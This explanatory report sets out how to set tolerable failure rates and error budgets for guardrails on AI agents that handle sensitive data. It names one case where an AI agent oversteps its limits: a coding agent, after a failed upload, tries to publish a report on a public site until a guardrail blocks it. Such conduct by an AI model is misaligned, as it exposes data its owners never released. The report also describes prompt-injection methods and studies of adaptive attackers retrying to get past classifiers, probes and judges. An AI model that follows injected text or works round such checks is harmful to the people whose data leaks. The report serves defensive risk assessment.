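# Failure-rate requirements and error budgets for security guardrails on AI agents that handle sensitive data

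## AI agents, guardrails and how their failures are counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It may search a mailbox, query a database or send a message, then take in the result and continue until the task is finished. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes agent systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Chu (2026) adds in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that an agent keeps state from one step to the next, unlike a model that takes one input and returns one output.

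Organisations give AI agents access to private mail and customer records because the work requires it. They also put guardrails around the agents, which are controls outside an agent's own judgement that inspect or limit what it reads, writes or does. Engineers can measure how often some guardrails fail, and somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. That decision requires a clear definition of what counts as a failure and what total the failures are divided by.

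### From one task to a chain of actions

Suppose an organisation runs an assistant for email and records, and an employee types "tell Ms Okafor when her refund went out". The model first produces a structured request that names a tool (search the mailbox) and its arguments (the customer's name). Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model and software repeat this cycle to open her message, look up her account, read the payment history, draft a reply and send it. Each tool call is one action, and the whole job is one task.

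Usually nobody approves the steps in between. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* notes that an agent can finish such multistep work without pausing, so a bad instruction can reach live data almost at once. Checking each step separately may also miss the problem because, as Chu points out, actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. For example, reading a payment history and sending an email are both routine, but emailing that history to the wrong address is a leak.

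### How sensitive data gets out

The harm at issue is a loss event, in which sensitive data reaches someone not entitled to it. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss with the company's own coding agent. An upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but a guardrail blocked the attempt. The email assistant could similarly expose data by attaching a full account history when the customer had asked only for a date, or by confusing two customers with the same surname.

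In prompt injection, an outside attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. He explains that this works because a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can prevent with queries that never treat data as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that no equivalent fix will ever exist for language models. Anyone who knows the email assistant's address can therefore attempt an attack by sending it an email.

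An agent can expose data to a user who should not have it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user of the internal network. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, whose guidance Help Net Security summarises, would run every query with the user's own permissions, so that forbidden records never reach the model. They reject relying on the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, to limit which records each user may see, because a user can get the agent to ignore an instruction.

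### Filters and deterministic controls

A filter is a guardrail that classifies content or actions as allowed or not, so it has an error rate. The most familiar kind is a text classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score each new piece of text. Text that scores above a chosen threshold counts as an attack. A language-model judge is a second language model with written instructions for ruling on what the agent reads or proposes to do. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. It is trained to detect patterns in those numbers that accompany, for example, an injected instruction.

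The coding agent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has two filters. One scans tool results and adds a warning when they look like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other, a judge, approves or blocks riskier actions before they run. The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive rationalisation could sway its decision, and the tool results, because they can contain injected text.

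A deterministic control enforces a fixed rule in code, such as a list of permitted recipients or a network setting that blocks all but a few named destinations. The same input always gets the same verdict, and rewording an email does not change who is on the list. NVIDIA recommends such controls as the first line of defence because its red team reliably got past safeguards that relied on a language model for enforcement. David C likewise puts more weight on limiting what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

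Fixed rules still fail when they leave a gap. For example, an administrator may forget to remove a former supplier from the recipient list, or the agent may send a permitted recipient somebody else's file. The rule fails every time the same situation comes up until someone closes the gap, so it makes little sense to give it a failure rate such as 1%.

### The two error rates

A filter's miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of harmful items or actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless ones that it stops. The two rates have different denominators, and improving one usually worsens the other.

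Anthropic's figures for its judge show a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the 17% is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

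A filter's miss rate also depends on which harmful actions the testers chose. The same two-stage judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands that experimenters had planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers. It missed 7% of the attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the filter against some of those attacks.

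That publication also reports a test of the whole system, including the model's own resistance to attack. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode's checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. Almost all of the resistance came from the models, so the result is weak evidence of how often the filter misses an attack. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, and attackers who could tune their attempts to the current ones might do better.

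### The example, and what 1% means in it

The figures for the email and records assistant are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They do not come from a survey or a real deployment.

- The assistant carries out 120,000 tasks a year.
- Each task takes 25 actions, which makes 3,000,000 actions a year.
- Of these, 60,000 send something outside the organisation.
- Outsiders make 1,000 injection attempts a year.

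That comes to about 330 tasks, 160 outgoing messages or files, and just under three attempts by outsiders a day. The number of attempts is the least certain assumption because the organisation has no control over it.

Suppose a vendor describes a guardrail as "99% effective". If we read this as one failure in a hundred, it could mean any of the following.

| What the 1% is a share of | Number a year | Failures a year |
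|---|---:|---:|
| Injection attempts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Outgoing actions | 60,000 | 600 |
| Tasks | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| All actions | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Years | 1 | 0.01 (one bad year in a hundred) |

The most and least demanding readings differ by a factor of three million. Many products also count by item, meaning a single piece of content that the filter scans. One attempt may involve ten items if the software cuts a long attachment into ten pieces before scanning.

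The failures in the table are not equally serious either. An injection that gets past a filter becomes a loss event only if the agent follows it and the data leaves the system. If the 30,000 failures are false alarms, they cause about 80 interruptions a day and no leaks. A miss rate of 1% per action applies only to harmful actions, so it does not produce 30,000 misses. To turn a miss rate into an expected number of losses, someone has to estimate how many harmful actions there will be.

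Overall accuracy is misleading for this purpose. If each of the 1,000 attempts led to exactly one harmful action and every other action was harmless, a filter that never blocked anything would be right about 2,999,000 of the 3,000,000 actions. It would have an accuracy of 99.97% with a miss rate of 100%.

### Where error budgets come from

Engineers have long decided in advance how much failure to accept. The version of this idea that software teams know best comes from site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping large online services running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, argues that perfect reliability is a poor goal because each further improvement costs more and, past a certain point, users cannot notice it. The people responsible for a product therefore set a target, and the gap between that target and perfection is the error budget. A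 target of 99.9% availability gives an error budget of 0.1%.

The unit also matters for availability. Measured in time, a 99.9% target allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Google mostly counts requests instead, because a service spread around the world is nearly always working somewhere. At a target of 99.99%, a service that handles 2.5 million requests in a day may fail 250 of them. If the email assistant had an availability target of 99.9% per task, it could fail to complete 120 tasks a year before anyone had to act.

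Monitoring records how much of the error budget each fault uses. Under a quarterly target of 99.999%, a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new features while some budget remains. If repeated faults exhaust it, developers pause releases and work on making the service more robust.

An error budget for data leaks is the number of loss events, or the amount of loss, that an organisation tolerates over a stated period. Google treats leaks as a separate class of failure. Its chapter compares a contacts service that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers would fix the first fault while the service kept running, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the second.

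A deeper difficulty in carrying the method over is that most outages happen without anyone searching for a weakness to exploit. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 major telecom incidents that national authorities reported to the EU's cybersecurity agency, of which 178 were outages. System failures, such as software bugs and failing hardware, caused 60% of the incidents, human error 19%, and natural phenomena, such as storms, 13%. Malicious actions, which include arson and cable cutting, caused 8%. These figures cover one industry and only its larger incidents.

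*The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a chapter from a later Google book published by O'Reilly, distinguishes reliability engineers, who plan for faults that are bound to occur sooner or later, from security engineers, who also have to plan for someone causing failures on purpose. The chapter adds that error budgets work for reliability partly because engineers can treat the failures of separate components as independent. The security of a combined system, it says, is harder to assess.

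The email assistant takes 3,000,000 actions, and its accidents should rise roughly in proportion to that number. Last year's accident rate is a fair guide to next year's as long as the system and its work stay much the same. Injection attempts don't follow this pattern. A filter that misses 1% of the attacks in a test set may still miss one particular wording nearly every time, and an outsider who finds that wording can send it again.

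## Deciding how much loss is tolerable

Before comparing filters, an organisation should name each loss event, grade it by how bad and how reversible it is, and write down how often each grade may happen. An organisation that starts with a vendor's figures tends to accept whatever failure rate the product has.

Work on AI agents often doesn't specify how much loss is tolerable. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Most of those stated no requirements at all, and the rest gave only loose goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one AI developer 4% for how it set its risk tolerance, partly because the developer ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. The assessors wanted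 a maximum acceptable risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

### Grading the loss

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice the problem in time. The ratings are judgements by the authors, who have not validated them against real incidents. For data leaks, reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because a stranger who has received a payment history can keep it forever, whereas an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup.

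The blog post *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* proposes a separate budget for each grade of failure. The most serious grade covers unauthorised actions that are irreversible or affect the outside world. The lower grades are, in descending order, wrong actions that someone can reverse, tasks that the agent abandons safely, and minor inefficiencies. The budget for the most serious grade is "effectively zero", which doesn't give testers a specific rate to test against.

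Separate budgets are useful because a combined score can hide the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes.

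Three grades are enough for the email and records assistant. The frequencies below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Grade | What happens | Can anyone undo it? | Tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Serious | A customer's payment history or identity documents reach an outsider | No | 0.1 a year |
| Moderate | A less sensitive record reaches a supplier, which confirms that it has deleted the file | Partly | 2 a year |
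| Minor | An employee without permission sees a record inside the company's own systems | Mostly | 20 a year |

A blocked message or an unfinished task is a nuisance, so it counts against the availability target rather than as a loss event. If the assistant could release the whole customer database in one action, its owner would have to add another grade of loss with a much lower tolerable frequency, or remove that ability.

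The table gives frequencies because words like "unlikely" are too vague to design against. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a numerical method of risk analysis, points out that people find "once in 10 years" easier to think about than a probability. Many organisations use coarser scales. The lowest rating on the University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* covers everything rarer than about once in five years, so an event expected once in 10 years gets the same rating as one expected once in 1,000 years.

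### Integrity levels and layers of protection

Safety engineers have long turned tolerable frequencies into requirements for equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for automatic protection systems, such as a valve that shuts when pressure in a tank rises too high.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
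| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The on-demand figures apply to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year. Equipment in frequent or continuous use has to meet the hourly figures. A guardrail that checks an agent's actions all day is in frequent use, so a vendor could not defend a 1% miss rate by citing the on-demand figures.

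A year has 8,760 hours, so 0.1 events a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is slightly too frequent even for level 1. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate about 11,000 times lower than the one tolerated for the assistant. The gap is reasonable because a leaked payment history does not kill anyone.

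Engineers often choose the level by layer of protection analysis, a method the chemical industry developed in the 1990s that examines one cause and one consequence at a time. Suppose a faulty gauge would make a tank overflow once every ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate an overflow once every 5,000 years. The protections must then cut the frequency by a factor of 500. If an alarm and the worker who responds to it fail one time in ten, they provide a factor of 10. An automatic shut-off valve must provide the remaining factor of 50, so it may fail on at most 2% of demands, which is level 1. This multiplication works only if the alarm and the valve fail independently.

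In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns against applying hardware failure-rate methods to AI. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, so engineers can measure an average failure rate. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as though failures were random, and she thinks the assumption fits machine-learning models even less well.

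Her objection rules out calling a filter "level 2" because it scored well in a test. An organisation can still decide how many disclosures it will accept, because that limit applies to outcomes and requires no assumption about how the software fails. It can also follow the same order as layer of protection analysis, setting the tolerable frequency first and then working out the required reduction.

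Khlaaf's own proposal still grades hazards by severity and likelihood, but only within a defined set of operating conditions. The assistant's owner would have to list the mailboxes, tools and types of record that the 0.1 covers. If the company later connected the assistant to medical claims, somebody would need to reassess the risk.

### Weighing the loss against the work

Expected loss is the frequency of an event multiplied by its cost. Suppose one serious disclosure costs the company $500,000 in investigation, compensation and lost business, and the assistant saves $5 on each task after running costs. The assistant then saves $600,000 a year on its 120,000 tasks and would break even at 1.2 serious disclosures a year. At 0.1 serious disclosures a year, the expected loss is $50,000 a year.

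This method works well for comparing designs. A control that reduces serious disclosures from 1 a year to 0.1 saves $450,000 a year on average, while a second control that cuts them tenfold again saves only $45,000. British safety law sets a stricter test, which requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Under that test, the company might have to buy the second control even if it cost somewhat more than $45,000 a year.

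*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) breaks the calculation down by type of threat. It multiplies each threat's likelihood by its impact and by the exposure that remains once the controls are working, then adds up the results. This makes it easier to see which estimate matters most and which one is a guess.

The cost of a disclosure is often a guess. In 2025 IBM research cited by Help Net Security, organisations with a high level of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach on average. That is a difference between groups of organisations, so it is little help in estimating the cost of one leak by one agent. A more basic problem is that customers bear much of the harm while the company keeps the savings. The break-even point of 1.2 disclosures a year is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

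Another method is to compare the agent with the process it replaces. Suppose employees used to do the same amount of work and made three serious disclosures in ten years, or 0.3 a year. An agent that does no worse adds no risk for customers. But with only three events, the employees' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.9 a year.

The comparison also works better for accidents than for attacks. Hidden text in an email has no effect on a clerk who never sees it, so the old records contain nothing comparable to prompt injection. An agent with a faulty instruction may also confuse two customers across hundreds of tasks before anyone notices, whereas a clerk usually makes that mistake once.

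### The assistant's tolerance

The company settles on 0.1 serious disclosures a year, a third of the estimated rate for its employees and a twelfth of the break-even rate. The final choice is a judgement and cannot be calculated.

If disclosures happened independently at a steady rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% in any year and 63% over ten years. Directors who would be shocked by one serious disclosure in a decade should choose a lower rate before anyone builds the system.

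The company splits the tolerance equally between attacks and accidents, at 0.05 a year each. It keeps the two separate because only accidents should increase in proportion to the assistant's workload, and because several years without accidents shouldn't justify tolerating more successful attacks.

No source establishes that an equal split between accidents and attacks is right, but *RAIL Guard* (2026) provides some evidence against giving accidents only a token share. It found that ambiguous prompts caused higher failure rates than deliberate attacks in every model it tested, and it infers that most of the risk in real use comes from ambiguous requests. However, it tested responsible behaviour in general, and a failure rate per prompt does not show how often such prompts arrive or how often data leaks as a result.

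Attacks are also likely to come in bursts. An average of 0.05 disclosures a year could mean one every 20 years, or ten in a single week every 200 years after an attacker finds an email that works and keeps sending it. The company counts every disclosure separately, so a burst of ten would use 200 years' worth of the allowance for attacks.

### The dispute over 99%

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, rejects accepting even a small failure rate in security. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), he argued that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he gives a failing grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

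Willison (2025) argues that the known fix for SQL injection in databases gives complete protection if programmers apply it correctly, contrary to the common objection that no security measure is perfect. If a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores the protection. A filter that misses 1% of attacks can't be corrected in the same way, because retraining it on one missed attack doesn't show how many others would get through.

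*The Economist* argued for tolerances by comparing AI developers with Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built bridges stronger than necessary. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025), a post about the article, Willison accepts the comparison for software built on language models in general but not for security, where attackers look for the weakest point. He would rather make the attack impossible, usually by removing the agent's means of sending data out.

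Practitioners who favour a risk-based approach think aiming for perfection misdirects effort. Root Evidence (2026), a company blog, compares the problem to bank robbery, which banks deter by making it not worth the risk, without turning every branch into a fortress. The blog recommends concentrating limited money where an AI system can act or reach sensitive data. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, holds that no one can credibly claim a list of technical controls removes every threat, so organisations should assess the remaining risk and add measures if it is unacceptable.

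The assistant's numbers support Willison's view of a 99% filter. With 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% miss rate lets through 10, which is 200 times the allowance of 0.05 for attacks. The company could meet its tolerance only if something else stopped 99.5% of those 10. The bank-robbery comparison doesn't help much here because a robber risks prison with every attempt, while someone who sends a malicious email risks very little and can send another.

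Even so, attackers may not always find the gap. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his email agent. None of their 6,000 attempts succeeded, which surprised Willison. A defence that failed 1% of the time would have leaked the secret about 60 times. But even if those attempts resembled real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000. At 1,000 attempts a year, that would mean 0.5 disclosures a year, ten times what the company has allotted to attacks. Professional criminals with more to gain might also try harder than volunteers.

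Willison's argument is weaker as a case against having any tolerance. If only zero leaks are acceptable, a design that would leak ten times a year and one that would leak once a century both fail, and the company has no basis for choosing between them. Willison's advice also depends on the stakes. In 2022 he allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that others should perhaps not exist until someone finds a robust solution. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

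*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* gives a practical way to combine the two views. Fixed rules determine which actions are permitted, and risk estimates are used only to rank the permitted actions or select which ones need review, so a mistaken estimate can't authorise a forbidden action. For the assistant, "never send identity documents to an address outside the approved list" can be an absolute rule, while the limit of 0.1 a year covers the total from every cause, including gaps in the rules.

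### What official guidance requires

No guidance from NIST, the NCSC, the software-security organisation OWASP or the standards body ISO appears to set a numerical failure rate for guardrails on AI agents, and neither does EU data-protection or AI law. Instead, they give organisations a duty to assess the risk and decide how much loss to tolerate.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines adequate security as security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of harm". It also says to expect highly capable attackers to defeat commonly available protections, and suggests that organisations respond partly by redesigning how they work. A later NIST report gives examples of risk tolerance and of how to record likelihood and impact. David C does not give an acceptable failure rate, and advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

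OWASP ranks prompt injection as the leading threat to applications built on language models, but a ranking does not establish how much of it to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and Khlaaf notes that people often confuse such management frameworks with an assessment of a particular system's risks. The guidance from AWS and SANS staff that Help Net Security summarises calls for human review of high-impact actions, however confident the system is. It grades actions by consequence but also sets no failure rate.

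The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the cost.

The EU's Court of Justice considered what this means after hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, according to the court's judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). One of them sought about €510 for her fear that someone would misuse her data. According to ICLR's law report, the court held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Judges must first identify the risks and then examine whether the security measures suited those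 risks, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law.

The judgment leaves room for a tolerance above zero, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) notes that the measures must still aim to avoid any breach as far as possible. According to the CJEU's press release, the organisation must also prove its measures were appropriate, and fear of misuse can itself count as damage.

Someone with authority therefore has to take responsibility for the tolerance. NIST uses "authorization" for a senior official's decision to let a system operate and explicitly accept the risk. For the assistant, a named director would sign the tolerance of 0.1, together with the operating conditions and cost estimates it is based on. The signature would help show that the company had assessed the risk, but customers could still claim compensation for a disclosure that fell within the error budget.

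## Setting the miss rate when attackers can try again

The company has allowed itself 0.05 serious disclosures a year from attacks and expects 1,000 injection attempts. An attacker whose first email fails can send another, so the miss rate the company can accept depends on how many tries attackers get and how much they improve with practice.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt ends in a disclosure. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

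1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The error budget is measured in disclosures, so the company also needs the expected number of successes, k × p. Setting 1,000 × p equal to 0.05 gives p = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one success in 20,000 attempts (the last row of the table). If every attack that a 99% filter missed led to a disclosure, five attempts would use up the year's budget.

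The limit of one in 20,000 applies to the whole system, so the filter can miss more than that if the agent ignores some of the injections it reads. If the agent obeyed one in ten of the injections that reached it, the filter could miss one in 2,000. This assumes that the emails the filter misses are no more likely to fool the agent than the ones it catches.

The expected number of disclosures in k attempts is k times the average success rate, even when attempts are not independent and disclosures come in bursts. The average has to include attempts by attackers who have learned from their failures, which a test with a fixed set of attacks leaves out.

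### Seven agents and 64 attempts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how retrying affects injection attacks on browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. Most of their injections came from live websites that a working browser agent had visited over the previous year. For each of 1,024 tasks, they put an injection into a page the agent had to read and checked whether it achieved the attacker's goal. If it failed, an automated attacker revised the text based on what the agent had done and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total.

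The middle column below shows what the formula predicts if the success rate on the first attempt applies to all 64.

| Model running the agent | Success on first attempt | Predicted within 64 | Measured within 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
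| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula's prediction is more than twice the measured figure for Sonnet 5 and less than half the measured figure for GPT-5.5. The first-attempt rates come from only 21 and 5 successful attacks, respectively, but chance variation in such small numbers isn't enough to explain either gap.

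The formula predicts too many successes because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and the 2.05% for Sonnet 5 is an average over all of them. The easy tasks fall early, and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones. In an extreme case, every attack would succeed on 2% of tasks and no attack would succeed on the other 98%, so the success rate would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 64. More generally, if each task has its own fixed success rate, the share that falls within 64 attempts can't exceed the formula's prediction from the average.

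Adaptation has the opposite effect, because p rises as the attacker learns. The result for GPT-5.5 matches a constant success rate of about 1.6% per attempt, more than three times the first-attempt rate. For Kimi K2, the equivalent rate is about 4.7%, eight times the first-attempt rate.

Both effects are probably present for every model, and they can cancel out. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the prediction almost exactly matches the result at 64 attempts, but only by coincidence. Chen and colleagues also report that the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks after eight attempts, while the formula predicts 28%. Success rose much faster than predicted and then slowed as only the harder tasks remained.

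GPT-5.5 looked about four times safer than Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but was twice as vulnerable when attackers had 64 attempts. A buyer who compared the two models on a single attempt would also have ranked them in the wrong order.

### What retrying does to a filter

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a filter that checked each page before the agent read it. The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages containing the original injections, a miss rate of 5.47%. If the attacks it missed had been no more effective than the rest, the filter would have cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18.

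| | First attempt | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 4.00% | 78.91% | 93.55% |
| With filter | 1.37% | 60.35% | 84.18% |

The filter cut first-attempt successes by a factor of about three, but after 64 attempts it had prevented only a tenth of the successes. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the filter, 848 had got past it. The filter did slow the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each unsuccessful case as 64 attempts. That could help if something else, such as a limit on attempts, stops the attacker early.

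The results also depend on the attacker's goal. Some attacks only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to change something in the system, such as a file or a message. Within 64 attempts, attacks that had to change the system succeeded on 7.90% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 28.52% with GPT-5.5, both well below the overall rates. For the other five models, the rate was between 59% and 91%. An attacker usually needs the email assistant to send something, so the rates for these attacks are probably the closer comparison.

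### When repetition does as well as adaptation

Adapting does not always help attackers in experiments. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested filters meant to stop people from using Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. The attacker was a language model that rewrote forbidden requests to get them past both the filter and Gemini's own refusals. It had up to ten turns per request and could learn from each failure.

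They ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests and counted how often the first turn worked. This gave each request its own success rate, which they used as p in the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, before adding up the results. Calculating request by request avoids the error that comes from averaging easy and hard cases first.

Repeating the first turn independently would have produced more successes than adapting, no matter how many turns followed. Giving the attacker examples of successes and failures from other runs made adapting better than repeating, but only by a negligible margin.

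This result is compatible with *BrowseSafe++* because the attacks differed. Kramár and colleagues studied attacks by the user, whereas prompt injection comes from an outsider. The first attempts in their study were also tailored to each request, and about 20% succeeded. *BrowseSafe++* started with copied injections that weren't written for the agent being tested, so some of the increase that looks like learning may come from replacing a generic attack with a tailored one. A low success rate for copied attacks is therefore poor evidence of how the email assistant would handle even the first email from an attacker who has studied it.

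### Stronger attackers and more queries

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave the attacker far more resources. In each of 100 invented scenarios, 16 attacking agents worked together and could query the target model up to 320 times in total. The attackers' goals were harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the injection tried to make the agent record health readings.

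Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. As defender, it withstood up to 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and up to 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 34% and 10%, respectively. Three models with publicly available weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had each resisted in only 1% of scenarios by the end.

Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios during the first 150 queries and in another 21 during the next 170, with no sign of slowing. If only a few scenarios had been vulnerable, successes should have become rarer. But with 100 scenarios the exact rates are uncertain, and nobody knows how many scenarios would have been breached after 1,000 queries.

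Stronger attacking models succeeded much more often. When Argon was the target, three weaker Gemini models had no successes within 150 queries in the main comparison, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, but in only 34% when the attacker was Argon. A test result can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model is released, even if the agent and its guardrails haven't changed.

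These percentages are not estimates of how often data would leak, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and tested attacks with harmless goals, which a model may refuse less readily than harmful ones. They chose harmless goals partly to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. They also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

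In a smaller test with Google's external defences switched on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The test also used an older defending model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and scenarios from another benchmark, so the result doesn't show how much the defences helped.

### Human attackers

A public challenge in 2024 and 2025 used a simulated email assistant much like the one in this example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get the assistant to send an unauthorised email. Participants couldn't read the assistant's replies, but they knew which defences it used and learned which stages each attempt had passed. The models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the attempts were distributed.

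In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. Among the teams that eventually beat a defence, the average number of submissions before the first success was:

- 89 against a text classifier
- 159 against a probe
- 506 against a language-model judge

An average of 89 failures implies a success rate of about 1.1%, and an average of 506 implies about 0.2%, only if every attempt had the same chance of success. That is doubtful because the results vary so widely. With a constant rate, the standard deviation (how far results typically lie from the average) would be about equal to the average, but for the text classifier it was 426, almost five times the average. Some teams needed far more attempts than others, so the company can't assume that an attacker with only 89 tries will usually fail.

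These averages also leave out teams that never succeeded. One scenario required attackers to steal a financial figure from another email. Against the newer of the two models in the challenge, 60% of the teams that tried this scenario eventually got past the text classifier and 32% got past the judge, so the judge looks better on both measures.

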